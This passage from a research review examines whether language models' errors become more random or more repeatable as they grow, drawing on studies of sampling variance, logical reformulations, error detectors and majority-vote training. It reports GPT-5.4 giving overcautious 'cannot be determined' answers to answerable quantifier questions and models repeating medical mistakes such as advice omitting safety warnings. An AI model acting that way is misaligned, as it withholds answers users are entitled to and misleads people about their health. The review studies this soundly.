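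However, when the researchers raised the reasoning budget, a setting that controls how much a model may reason, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. Faghih and colleagues likewise found that Qwen3 models were more consistent across rewordings with reasoning switched on, although many mismatches remained. Long reasoning is therefore probably not harmful in itself. An attempt may run long because the model started with a wrong approach or keeps switching between two answers, and a larger budget may give it time to correct the mistake.

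Averaging several answers removes variance more reliably. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as theory predicts, so an average of 32 answers had about 3% of the variance of a single answer. Bias did not change. A user can therefore remove most of the disagreement between repeated answers to a hard question by averaging more of them, but this doesn't correct an error that recurs every time. Averaging also isn't possible when a model takes actions it cannot undo.

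On some hard questions, models vary little from one run to the next. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) describes a test in which four models, including GPT-5, each worked through 200 questions several times, taking a series of actions in each run. The researchers classed 36 questions as hard because fewer than 40% of all runs got them right. Of the 144 combinations of a model and a hard question, the model behaved consistently in 61 and was consistently wrong in 52 of those. Most consistent answers were bound to be wrong because the researchers had selected questions that most runs got wrong. Still, repeating the question would not have revealed the error in more than a third of the 144 cases. Under more lenient marking, consistent behaviour on hard questions was no longer associated with lower accuracy.

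### A model trained to imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also looked for slow-shrinking variance in a task simple enough to control completely. They trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables:

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^{\top}A(x-b).$$

The lowest point is $b$, and the matrix $A$ makes the bowl much steeper in some directions than in others. The program moves downhill in steps of fixed length. Each network learned to predict the next step from the current position, writing it one digit at a time, as a language model writes words.

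The researchers tested each network from 4,096 starting points, letting it take 2,048 steps from each, with each step starting where the last one ended. Bias measures how far the average end point is from $b$, and variance measures how widely the end points scatter. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance. Error-incoherence rose with the number of steps in networks of every size.

The experiment shows how small inaccuracies can build up over a long task, which may be why variance persists in long reasoning. It does not measure self-contradiction directly, because the networks always chose the most probable next digit and so followed the same path from the same starting point. The scatter came from comparing different starting points.

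### The same comparison for famous and obscure people

The evidence so far concerns repeated answers to one question, but Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested answers to different questions in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*. They gave models lists of 20 people or works and asked which came first in every pair. As with preferences, answers that form a cycle are contradictory. For each list, the researchers looked for the order that agreed with the most answers, then counted the answers that conflicted with the best order they found. The table gives that count as a percentage of the 190 pairs.

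| Model | Recent figures | Artistic works | Ancient figures | Ancient divided by recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.2% | 8.4% | 18.5% | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1% | 3.7% | 9.5% | 9.0 |
| o1-mini | 14.5% | 21.9% | 36.8% | 2.5 |
| o4-mini | 3.7% | 14.7% | 14.7% | 4.0 |

The recent figures include Steve Jobs and Michael Jackson, while the "ancient" ones include Wace, a medieval Norman writer from Jersey. Both lists involve the same logic, so the gap probably comes from the models' knowledge. The gap also widens as models become more capable. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base as DeepSeek-V3, was a quarter as inconsistent as V3 on recent figures but half as inconsistent on ancient ones. OpenAI's o4-mini improved on the older o1-mini by a factor of 3.9 on recent figures and 2.5 on ancient ones.

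Both comparisons match the pattern of Model H, where "hard" means dependent on rare knowledge. But the counts are small. DeepSeek-R1's 1.1% is two answers, and one more conflicting answer would have lowered its ratio from 9 to 6. The results for artistic works also don't fully fit the pattern, because o4-mini improved on o1-mini less there than on ancient figures.

### One difficult rule in a medical assessment

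In a larger test, the subject matter stays the same and the rules vary. For *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge whether flaws in clinical trials might have distorted the results. The models used a procedure from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. An assessor answers 22 questions about a trial in five areas, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments. A decision map turns the answers in each area into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk. The models answered the questions and rated each area themselves, and Huang and colleagues checked whether each rating matched the one the map gave for the model's own answers.

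In eight of the ten models, mismatches were most common in the area covering departures from the treatment the trial's designers intended. Three pairs of models from the same developers give some idea of how mismatches change with capability.

| Area | Baichuan M2 to M3 | Gemini 3 Flash to 3.1 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment to treatments | 17.1% to 10.2% | 7.0% to 4.9% | 9.1% to 7.9% |
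| Departures from intended treatment | 58.4% to 64.7% | 49.8% to 41.5% | 77.3% to 52.7% |
| Missing data | 50.1% to 15.6% | 9.4% to 12.1% | 54.2% to 81.0% |
| Measurement of the outcome | 35.3% to 10.5% | 3.0% to 2.5% | 36.2% to 27.6% |
| Selective reporting | 54.6% to 36.1% | 11.2% to 0.9% | 22.7% to 23.1% |

Baichuan's medical models fit the view best. M3 was more consistent than M2 in four areas but less consistent on departures from treatment, which rose from 27% to 47% of all mismatches. In the Gemini pair, that share rose only from 62% to 67%. The Llama pair shows the opposite pattern, since consistency improved greatly on departures and fell sharply on missing data, but Llama 4 Maverick was barely more consistent overall than its predecessor. Each model was tested only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

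Huang and colleagues blame this area's complex decision map. Cochrane's rule has two parts, one about what happened during the trial and one about how the researchers analysed the results. The area counts as low risk only if both parts do, and as high risk if either part does. When the models only had to take the worst of their five ratings as the overall rating, they did so in 94% to 100% of cases. The trials and the medicine were the same, so the two-part rule seems to have caused the difficulty.

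Some of these mismatches may be false alarms. In one published example, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered that patients and staff knew who was getting which treatment, that this had led to no departures, and that the analysis was appropriate. It rated the area low risk, and the benchmark counted a contradiction because its map from answers to ratings gives "some concerns". But Cochrane's published criteria allow a low-risk rating when everyone knew the treatments and no departures resulted. Such cases probably don't explain most of the mismatches, because when only one of the two ratings agreed with the experts, it was usually the one derived from the model's answers. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, only the derived rating agreed with the experts 129 times, and only the model's own rating did so 79 times.

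### Why Bayes' rule improved less than negation

The complexity of the rule may also explain why GPT-4 improved so much less on Bayes' rule than on negation in the 2023 forecasting tests by Fluri and colleagues. The negation check compares two forecasts, while the Bayes' rule check relates four, two of them conditional. Fluri and colleagues concluded that more complex checks might keep exposing errors even if models improved drastically.

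Part of the contrast comes from how they scored the checks. The negation score is simply how far the two probabilities are from adding up to 1, but the score for Bayes' rule is a square root:

$$\sqrt{\left|P(A \mid B)P(B) - P(B \mid A)P(A)\right|}.$$

The two products therefore need to differ by only slightly more than 0.04 to exceed the 0.2 threshold for a strong violation. Suppose a model gives two events a 50% chance each, puts A at 60% if B happens, and puts B at 70% if A happens. The two products are 0.30 and 0.35, and the score is 0.22, a strong violation. Forecasts of 50% and 60% for an event and its opposite score only 0.1, which is below the threshold.

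The stricter scoring explains why violations of Bayes' rule were common, but not why they persisted. The average score fell from 0.34 to 0.10 on negation and from 0.28 to 0.25 on Bayes' rule. Squaring the Bayes averages roughly undoes the square root and suggests that the typical difference shrank by about 20%, compared with about 70% for negation. The Bayes figure is much less certain because it is based on only 51 sets of questions, compared with 175 pairs for negation. The questions were forecasts without an answer key, which may itself produce contradictions.

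### Contradictions about cats and mammals

Models can make mistakes on complex logic even when the facts are trivial. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 simple reasoning questions and four reformulations of each. One original question is whether cats are mammals, and one of its reformulations is "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" Without extra reasoning, GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly in April 2026, but it correctly answered all five versions of only 86.6% of them.

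Getting all five versions right is a stricter test than avoiding contradictions, since a model that answered all five wrongly would also fail. But GPT-5.4 failed 47 families and got only about four original questions wrong, so in at least 43 families it answered the original correctly and then contradicted that answer on a reformulation. Gu and Chen ran the same test with GPT-5.4's reasoning set to high. The table gives the number of failed families out of 50 in each category.

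| Category | Without reasoning | With high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nested negation ("not the case that it is not true") | 25 | 3 |
| Conditional fallacies | 8 | 1 |
| Propositional logic ("if", "and", "or") | 7 | 0 |
| Quantifiers ("all", "some") | 4 | 40 |
| Syllogisms | 3 | 3 |
| De Morgan's laws (negating "and" and "or") | 0 | 0 |
| Inference in several steps | 0 | 0 |
| All categories | 47 | 47 |

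The overall failure rate stayed the same while the failures moved from nested negation to quantifiers. Neither the subject matter nor the difficulty of the original questions had changed. With high reasoning, GPT-5.4 wrongly answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions, including 24 of the 50 originals. GPT-5.4 may therefore have given the same overcautious answer to every version in some of those families, which would be a consistent error rather than a contradiction.

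From GPT-5.4-mini to the larger GPT-5.4, contradictions fell most on the type of reformulation where they had been most common, which is the opposite of what happens in Model H. GPT-5.4-mini did worst on contrapositives, which turn "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". It failed 27.6% of them, and GPT-5.4 failed 6.2%. Both models failed 1.3% of the sentences that Gu and Chen had only put into the passive voice.

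Some failures may come more from language than from logic. In everyday English, "no" in reply to "Is the ground not wet?" can mean either that the ground is wet or that it isn't. A model that reasons correctly would seem to contradict itself if its "no" were read the wrong way.

### The operation or the subject

Lin and colleagues also tested models on a map of 20 invented places, which no model could have known about beforehand. The models had to work out the direction from one place to another. The researchers gave the positions as coordinates, as distances from one central place, or as a chain of distances from each place to the next. The table shows how often the models' answers to east-west comparisons conflicted with the supplied facts.

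| Model | Coordinates | Distances from the centre | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 4.7% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 26.7% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A model given coordinates only has to compare two numbers, but a model given the chain may have to add up as many as 19 distances before it can compare the ends. The reasoning models, R1 and o4-mini, made fewer errors or none where GPT-4o did poorly, and the chain was the last form to cause errors. The task looks easy and the facts are the same in every form, so the number of steps must make it hard. In a similar test, the models received ten family relationships among 11 people and had to infer the rest. GPT-4o got 13.7% of the relationships wrong, R1 9.8% and o4-mini 2.0%, even though no inference needed more than five steps. In both tests the researchers counted errors against the supplied facts, so some of the errors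 may be consistent with one another.

These findings fit the view well if "hard" means that a question requires many steps or an awkward logical operation, and contradict it only if "hard" refers to the question's subject. But the subject matters too, since the same simple comparison produced far more contradictions for medieval writers than for recent celebrities. To separate the two influences, researchers would have to test them in combination, for example by asking several sizes of one model about both Steve Jobs and Wace, in plain sentences and in nested negations. Questions about Wace should produce contradictions even in plain sentences if the subject is the cause, and questions about Steve Jobs should produce them once the negations are nested if the operation is the cause.

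Attempts to make models more consistent suggest that how often a model contradicts itself depends strongly on the logical relation being tested, not only on the question. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each forecasting question and answer both together. Strong violations of negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and those of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%, a change they do not consider significant. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusted its forecasts to make them agree. Repeated adjustment for negation cut the share of failed negation checks from 43% to 9%, while repeated adjustment for paraphrases left it at 44%. The paraphrase adjustment made the average negation violation about a third smaller, so the benefit carried over in part. Neither experiment made the model more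 capable, but both showed that a model made much more consistent on one logical relation could still fail often on another, even with the same kind of question.

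## The view that contradictions turn into consistent errors

A model can stop contradicting itself and still be wrong. An older model might name Sydney as the capital of Australia on half its attempts and Melbourne on the other half, while its successor names Sydney every time. If this happened often enough, a stronger model would resemble the invented Model F, most of whose errors produce no contradiction.

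### Consistent errors in nine models

Tan and colleagues provide the main evidence for this view. They tested nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They counted a wrong answer as inconsistent if it failed their 15-sample test for self-consistent errors. On the science questions of SciQ, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly. The table gives their counts for the trivia questions of TriviaQA.

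| Model | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
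| Qwen2.5 72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

Self-consistent errors rose sharply across the smallest models and then levelled off or fell. From the 8B to the 70B Llama model they fell by 21%, compared with 54% for inconsistent errors. (For Qwen2.5 7B, the paper also gives a lower total of 4,638, which would make the Qwen counts almost flat from 7B upwards.) Among the larger models, self-consistent errors on trivia therefore declined more slowly than inconsistent ones, or not at all, and so made up a growing share of all errors.

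The counts leave out questions that a model declined to answer, which may be why both families made more total errors at their second-smallest size than at their smallest. Some of the early rise in self-consistent errors could therefore come from questions that the smallest models declined.

The sampling method also affects which errors count as consistent. Tan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which makes a model's most likely answer even more likely. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer a probability of 80% and the right answer 20%. If each answer is a single word, a temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them, so the wrong answer rises to 94%. The model would give that answer 15 times in a row about 40% of the time, compared with 4% at a temperature of 1.

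*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) describes errors in which a model answers wrongly despite giving the right answer a probability of at least 20%. These made up a larger share of the errors of larger models in both the Qwen and Llama families. A model that repeats the same wrong answer at a low temperature may therefore give varying answers at a higher one.

Tan and colleagues give two examples of self-consistent errors. Asked for the lightest widely used structural metal, a model answered aluminium, although magnesium is lighter. Asked which moon appears when the Earth is between the Moon and the Sun, a model answered a new moon instead of a full moon. Tan and colleagues found blogs and informal articles that make the same claim about aluminium, and suggest that models may learn such misconceptions from web pages. They attribute the other error to confusion between two closely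 related concepts. They say later training on human-written examples may also cause consistent errors. These explanations are tentative because they could not examine the models' full training data.

Related questions might still expose some of these errors, for example if the same model also answers that a new moon occurs when the Moon is in the middle. Tan and colleagues compared only repeated answers to the same question, so their results show that larger models make many errors that resampling cannot expose, but not how many of those errors related questions would also fail to expose, as happens with flips.

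### How well detectors find consistent errors

The same researchers tested several error detectors that don't need an answer key when used. They scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ.

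| Detector | What it uses | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | How widely ten sampled answers differ in meaning | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Answer probability | The probability of the words in the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Self-assessment | The model's own judgement of whether the answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe | A small network that reads the model's internal activity | 0.92 | 0.79 |

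Semantic entropy's performance fell almost by definition, because it detects errors by measuring disagreement between samples, and Tan and colleagues selected errors on which all samples agreed. It did slightly worse than guessing because samples sometimes disagree about right answers too.

The decline of the other detectors is more informative because they do not depend on disagreement between samples. The model also gave its self-consistent errors relatively high probabilities and tended to endorse them when asked. The probe kept much of its accuracy, which suggests that the model's internal activity still differs somewhat between right answers and consistent errors. But the probe needs labelled examples for training, and it did worse when trained on one collection of questions and tested on the other.

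### The same model with reasoning on and off

Larger models differ from smaller ones in more than size, so a comparison between them cannot show what makes errors more consistent. Althoubi avoids this by comparing the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. Two models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, each answered 1,171 problems eight times in each mode. The problems came from three competition maths benchmarks (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) and two multiple-choice benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro).

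The collision index is Althoubi's name for the probability that two wrong answers match. If a model gives $n$ wrong answers to a problem, and $n_a$ of them are the particular answer $a$, then

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Suppose six of a model's eight answers are wrong, and of those six, four are 12, one is 15 and one is 20. Both answers are 12 in 12 of the 30 ordered pairs of wrong answers, so the index is 12/30, or 0.4. It would be 1 if all six wrong answers were the same and 0 if they were all different.

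The index rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons. But the models made errors on fewer problems with reasoning, and these may have been problems that tend to produce one particular wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which the model made at least two errors in each mode. The table gives the index without and with reasoning, and the number of problems in the matched comparison.

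| Collection and model | All problems with two or more errors | Matched problems | Number matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 8B | 0.38 to 0.51 | 0.37 to 0.46 | 21 |
| MATH-500, 32B | 0.30 to 0.49 | 0.30 to 0.45 | 19 |
| AIME, 8B | 0.14 to 0.26 | 0.13 to 0.26 | 28 |
| AIME, 32B | 0.10 to 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.19 | 28 |
| AMC, 8B | 0.22 to 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.27 | 12 |
| AMC, 32B | 0.16 to 0.59 | too few problems | 7 |
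| GPQA-Diamond, 8B | 0.65 to 0.77 | 0.64 to 0.77 | 94 |
| GPQA-Diamond, 32B | 0.61 to 0.74 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 77 |
| MMLU-Pro, 8B | 0.60 to 0.75 | 0.62 to 0.74 | 60 |
| MMLU-Pro, 32B | 0.59 to 0.77 | 0.68 to 0.77 | 47 |

All nine matched comparisons show an increase, and the typical increase is nearly as large as before. Most comparisons include so few problems that only a few of the increases are clear enough to rule out chance individually. The evidence for a real effect is that all nine agree, although they come from only two models.

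Reasoning made the errors more alike, but it also left far fewer problems on which this mattered. Althoubi uses the term "danger zone" for the share of problems that a model gets right on fewer than half its attempts, because a majority vote is likely to fail on them. Averaged over the ten comparisons, this share fell from 37% to 14% with reasoning on.

Multiplying the published collision index by the number of problems with at least two errors gives roughly the number of problems on which two wrong answers picked at random would match. With reasoning, this number fell for the 8B model from about 44 to 13 on MATH-500, from 88 to 77 on GPQA-Diamond and from 60 to 49 on MMLU-Pro. It fell in all nine comparisons for which Althoubi gives the necessary counts. By this measure, reasoning reduced the number of consistent errors, even though it increased their share of all errors.

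The practical effect was also modest. On the four collections other than MATH-500, reasoning lowered the AUROC of agreement between samples from 0.87 to 0.81 in the 8B model and from 0.89 to 0.83 in the 32B model, so agreement still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. These scores cover all of a model's errors, whereas the 0.46 that Tan and colleagues reported covers only errors they had selected for complete agreement.

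### Model size and the concentration of errors

In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (October 2026) measured how concentrated errors were in a similar way. They asked models each question 20 times, kept the questions on which the most common answer was wrong, and calculated what share of the wrong samples gave that answer. On many questions, every wrong sample gave the same answer. Shen and Yao report that errors were more concentrated in larger models and in models built for reasoning, but they show this only in a graph. Their selection of questions also favours concentrated errors, since a wrong answer is more likely to be the most common when the errors agree.

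Althoubi's figures show no uniform effect of size. The 32B Qwen3 model had a lower collision index than the 8B one in eight of ten comparisons, five with reasoning off and three with it on. But in the Gemma 3 and Olmo 3 families, the larger of two models had a higher index on all three collections for which Althoubi reports figures. The larger models make errors on fewer problems, so each comparison also involves a somewhat different set of problems.

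Shen and Yao also examined whether reasoning corrects a model's initial errors. They had two Qwen3 models answer each question directly, then again after reasoning. The table shows how often the initial answer was wrong and, when it was, how often the model repeated the same wrong answer. The last column is the product of these two rates, which is the share of all questions on which an error persisted.

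| Questions and model | Initially wrong | Errors repeated after reasoning | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, 8B | 52% | 26% | 14% |
| MMLU-Pro, 80B | 41% | 32% | 13% |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories), 8B | 42% | 62% | 26% |
| MuSR, 80B | 38% | 59% | 22% |
| DetectBench (finding implicit clues), 8B | 44% | 36% | 15% |
| DetectBench, 80B | 39% | 35% | 14% |

On MMLU-Pro, the larger model repeated a higher proportion of its initial errors, but the share of all questions with a persistent error hardly changed. This resembles Tan and colleagues' trivia results, where consistent errors made up a larger share of a shrinking total.

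Shen and Yao's work also suggests how a model might pick the wrong answer when two of its own answers disagree. They recorded Qwen3-8B's answer partway through its reasoning and again at the end. When the two differed, they showed the model both, without saying which came later, and asked it to choose. It chose the later answer in over 95% of cases. On MuSR it never chose the earlier answer when only that one was right, though this comparison rests on at most 43 disagreements. A model that so strongly favours the answer from its longer reasoning may discard a right answer, along with the contradiction that could have revealed the error.

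Errors can also become more regular across different questions. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) examines multiplication errors and calls an error structured if the answer is wrong by a multiple of 10, up to 100. For example, 34 × 29 is 986, so an answer of 1,006 is wrong by 20. In larger models, a larger share of the errors was structured, probably because the models shifted from recalling products to working them out and occasionally got one digit wrong. This result doesn't show whether a model would make the same error again.

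### Consistent errors in finance, medicine and research tasks

Most of these experiments used fairly small models. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 financial questions, mostly from professional exams. They made three versions of each question for each of ten kinds of change, such as reordering the options, translating the text or adding irrelevant details. They then scored how well the answers to the original and the three versions agreed, from 0 to 1.

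Of the 2,014 errors, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8, and in 78% of those the wrong answers were identical. Changing a question in several ways is a stronger test than repeating it word for word, so these errors are harder to expose than the ones Tan and colleagues reported.

Of the errors, 60% were highly consistent, but so were about 90% of all the cases. Only 6% of the highly consistent cases were errors, compared with 34% of the others, so consistency was good evidence that an answer was right. Most errors were still consistent because these models nearly always gave consistent answers.

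Zhang and colleagues argue that the result is robust because it barely depends on the threshold for high consistency. For multiple-choice questions, this follows largely from the scoring formula. Three matching answers out of four score 0.59 and four score 1, with no score in between, so any threshold from 0.6 to 1 selects the same cases. Consistent errors also made up a larger share of errors on harder material, with 48% on the first level of an exam for financial analysts and 58% on the second. But the study does not compare older models with newer ones or smaller models with larger ones, so it cannot show whether this share is growing.

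Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, compared ten models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked each model to produce something with a given property, such as a valid example of a concept, and then asked it whether the result had that property. A model counted as consistent if it answered yes. They then compared each model's consistency with how often it repeated physician-confirmed medical mistakes from an existing collection.

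The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy on standard medical questions. An increase of 0.1 in consistency, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. However, the link held only between models. A single model did not clearly make more mistakes on the medical concepts it applied most consistently. The result therefore depends on differences among just ten models.

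Those differences need not reflect capability. GPT-4o, the oldest of the OpenAI models tested, was among the most consistent on several tests. A model that tends to say yes would also score well for approving its own work, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they did not fully separate this tendency from consistent use of a concept. The link also weakened substantially when they removed one of the twelve tests, which was about right answers with incomplete explanations. Those incomplete explanations resemble some of the medical mistakes, such as advice that leaves out a safety warning.

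The 200-question test in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* bears more directly on the claim about capability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more accurate than the older Llama 3.1 70B, but it behaved consistently and was wrong on 20 questions, compared with 11 for Llama. Such cases made up 61% of Claude's errors and 25% of Llama's. This fits the view that contradictions turn into consistent errors, but the models come from different companies, the difference is only nine questions, and "consistent" here means that ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions.

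Some of the answers marked as consistent errors were correct. For example, the marking program rejected "Pasek and Paul" because the answer key had "Pasek & Paul". On the hardest questions, about 30% of the 52 cases marked as consistently wrong were correct answers rejected for this kind of reason. Under the original marking, three of the four models were 4 to 6 percentage points less accurate on hard questions where they were consistent than on those where they were not. Under marking by word overlap, all four were 9 to 16 points more accurate where they were consistent. The results on hard questions therefore don't show that consistency is a warning sign, although about three dozen of the consistent errors were genuine.

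Incorrect marking is a general problem for this view. If an answer key is wrong, a model that knows the right answer will give it every time and appear to make a consistent error. Better models would make more of these apparent errors and fewer real ones. Tan and colleagues compared 300 of their automatic grades with human judgements and found only one disagreement, so the grading itself seems reliable. But that comparison would not reveal mistakes in the answer key if the human relied on the same key.

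### Following the same questions from one model to another

A stable count of consistent errors doesn't show that contradictions turned into them. The invented figures below describe two scenarios, each with the same 100 questions. In both, a smaller model gives 60 right answers, 30 inconsistent errors and 10 consistent ones, while a larger model gives 80 right answers, 10 inconsistent errors and 10 consistent ones.

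| Smaller model's answer | Larger model's answer | Without conversion | With conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Inconsistent error | Right | 20 | 10 |
| Inconsistent error | Inconsistent error | 10 | 10 |
| Inconsistent error | Consistent error | 0 | 10 |
| Consistent error | Consistent error | 10 | 0 |
| Consistent error | Right | 0 | 10 |

If no contradictions turn into consistent errors, the larger model corrects 20 inconsistent errors and keeps all the old consistent ones. If some do, it corrects the old consistent errors but makes 10 new consistent errors on questions where the smaller model's answers varied. Researchers can tell these scenarios apart only by sampling both models repeatedly on the same questions and recording how the answers to each one change.

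No published study appears to have done this for language models of different sizes. Tan and colleagues came close by checking whether other models made the same consistent errors as Qwen2.5 7B, which made 4,638 on trivia. The 3B model consistently made the same error in only 311 of those cases (7%), and the 72B model in 657 (14%). So although the totals are stable, most of the individual errors differ between models, which is hard to explain if larger models merely keep the consistent errors of smaller ones. This also suggests that wrong answer keys account for few of these errors, since errors caused by a wrong key would tend to recur at every size.

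Some of the turnover is due to chance. A wrong answer that appears on 95% of samples passes the 15-sample test less than half the time, so even two runs of the same model would produce different lists. The figures also don't show what the 3B model did on the other 93% of the questions. It may have given varying wrong answers, as the conversion view requires, but it may also have answered correctly, declined to answer, or consistently given a different wrong answer.

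Other studies follow the same questions across sizes but don't measure whether errors repeat:

- *ARBOR* (2026) tracks reasoning failures in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. The kinds of failure associated with wrong answers did not become rarer with size, but the researchers ran each size only once.
- *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examines questions about images that a smaller model answers correctly and a larger one gets wrong. These are new errors, not old ones that became consistent.
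- *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) compares small image classifiers. The published overlap implies that the smallest classifier also misclassified nearly nine tenths of the images that the largest got wrong. This measures which images cause errors, not whether a model's answers to one image vary.

Althoubi's experiment comes closest to the required test, although it compares two modes of one model instead of two model sizes. Without reasoning, the 8B model made at least two errors in eight attempts on 135 GPQA-Diamond problems. With reasoning, 41 of these dropped out of that group, mostly because the model now got them right on nearly every attempt. On the remaining 94, the collision index rose by 0.13, equivalent to two random wrong answers matching on about 12 more problems. On MATH-500, 96 of 117 problems dropped out, and the rise on the remaining 21 was equivalent to about two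 more problems. Some wrong answers thus became more consistent on the same questions, but correction was several times as common.

### When training rewards agreement

Contradictions sometimes turn into consistent errors under one kind of training, called majority-vote training. The model answers a question many times, and the training program treats the most common answer as correct and adjusts the model to make that answer more likely. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if the most common answer is wrong, the program rewards it and gives right answers no reward. The wrong answer then gets more votes in the next round, until the model gives almost nothing else.

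*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an extreme example from training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in this way on AIME 2025, a set of 30 difficult maths problems. The model's most common answer to a problem was almost always wrong from the start. During training, its share of the samples rose towards 100%, while accuracy fell to zero. The model nearly stopped contradicting itself on these problems because it had settled on wrong answers.

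This outcome depends on the training method. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a similar tendency to collapse and a remedy. The researchers took the majority answers from an earlier, fixed version of the model, so wrong answers could no longer gain votes from one round to the next. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) goes further and argues that wrong majority answers often do little harm. Each training step combines many questions, and the wrong answers push the model in unrelated directions that largely cancel out, while improvements that help with many questions add up. The researchers trained only one model, for a short time, but they measured the same cancelling in five models. They expect consistent errors to take hold when training repeats the same questions many times, as it must with a set as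 small as AIME 2025, or when many questions involve the same widespread misconception.

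## Whether errors on hard questions become more random or more repeatable

Hägele and colleagues found that larger models' errors on the hardest questions tend to be more random. Tan and colleagues found that larger models repeat a greater share of their errors on every attempt, and Althoubi found that a model's wrong answers become more alike when it reasons. Error consists of bias, which is repeatable, and variance, which is random, so their shares cannot both grow. If the three studies had measured the same thing on the same questions, at least one would have to be wrong.

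### Shares and amounts

Some of the apparent conflict comes from confusing variance's share of the error with the amount of variance. Suppose that bias² on a set of hard questions falls from 0.60 in a small model to 0.20 in a large one, while variance falls from 0.40 to 0.25. Total error falls from 1.00 to 0.45, but error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises from 40% to 56%. The large model's errors are more random in this sense, even though its answers vary less than the small model's.

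Repeated (self-consistent) errors also made up a larger share of trivia errors in the 70B Llama model than in the 8B model, even though there were fewer of them. Neither rising share means that a user of the larger model sees more errors of that kind.

### Two measures of the same eight answers

The studies also use different measures. Althoubi's collision index compares wrong answers only with each other, while variance also counts switches between right and wrong answers. In the invented example below, a model answers a four-option question eight times at each of three stages of development. The correct answer is A, and the last three columns use squared error.

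| Stage | Answers | Collision index | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | B four times, C twice, D twice | 0.29 | 1.38 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Middle | A four times, B four times | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Late | A six times, B twice | 1 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.75 |

Between the early and middle stages, the collision index rises because all the remaining wrong answers are B. Error-incoherence rises too, because the model now switches between A and B. One researcher could report that the errors had become more repeatable and another that they had become more random, and both would be right. (The logarithmic measure that Hägele and colleagues use for their main results gives 0.50, 0.95 and 1.00 for the three stages, so it rises as well.)

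When a model gives only one wrong answer to a question, on a share $p$ of its attempts, bias² is $2p^2$ and variance is $2p(1-p)$, so

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{2p(1-p)}{2p^2 + 2p(1-p)} = 1-p.$$

If a model makes the same mistake every time it gets a question wrong, error-incoherence equals the share of right answers. This may be part of the reason error-incoherence rises with model size on hard questions. A small model may get such a question wrong every time, while a larger one gets it right on some attempts and makes the same mistake on the rest.

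Tan and colleagues' test separates random errors from repeatable ones in yet another way. If a model gives the same wrong answer on 90% of attempts and the right answer on the rest, bias makes up 90% of its error. But the error would fail the 15-sample test about four times in five, and would then be counted as inconsistent. A fall in the number of errors the test counts as inconsistent is therefore not the same as a fall in variance.

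### Recalling facts and reasoning at length

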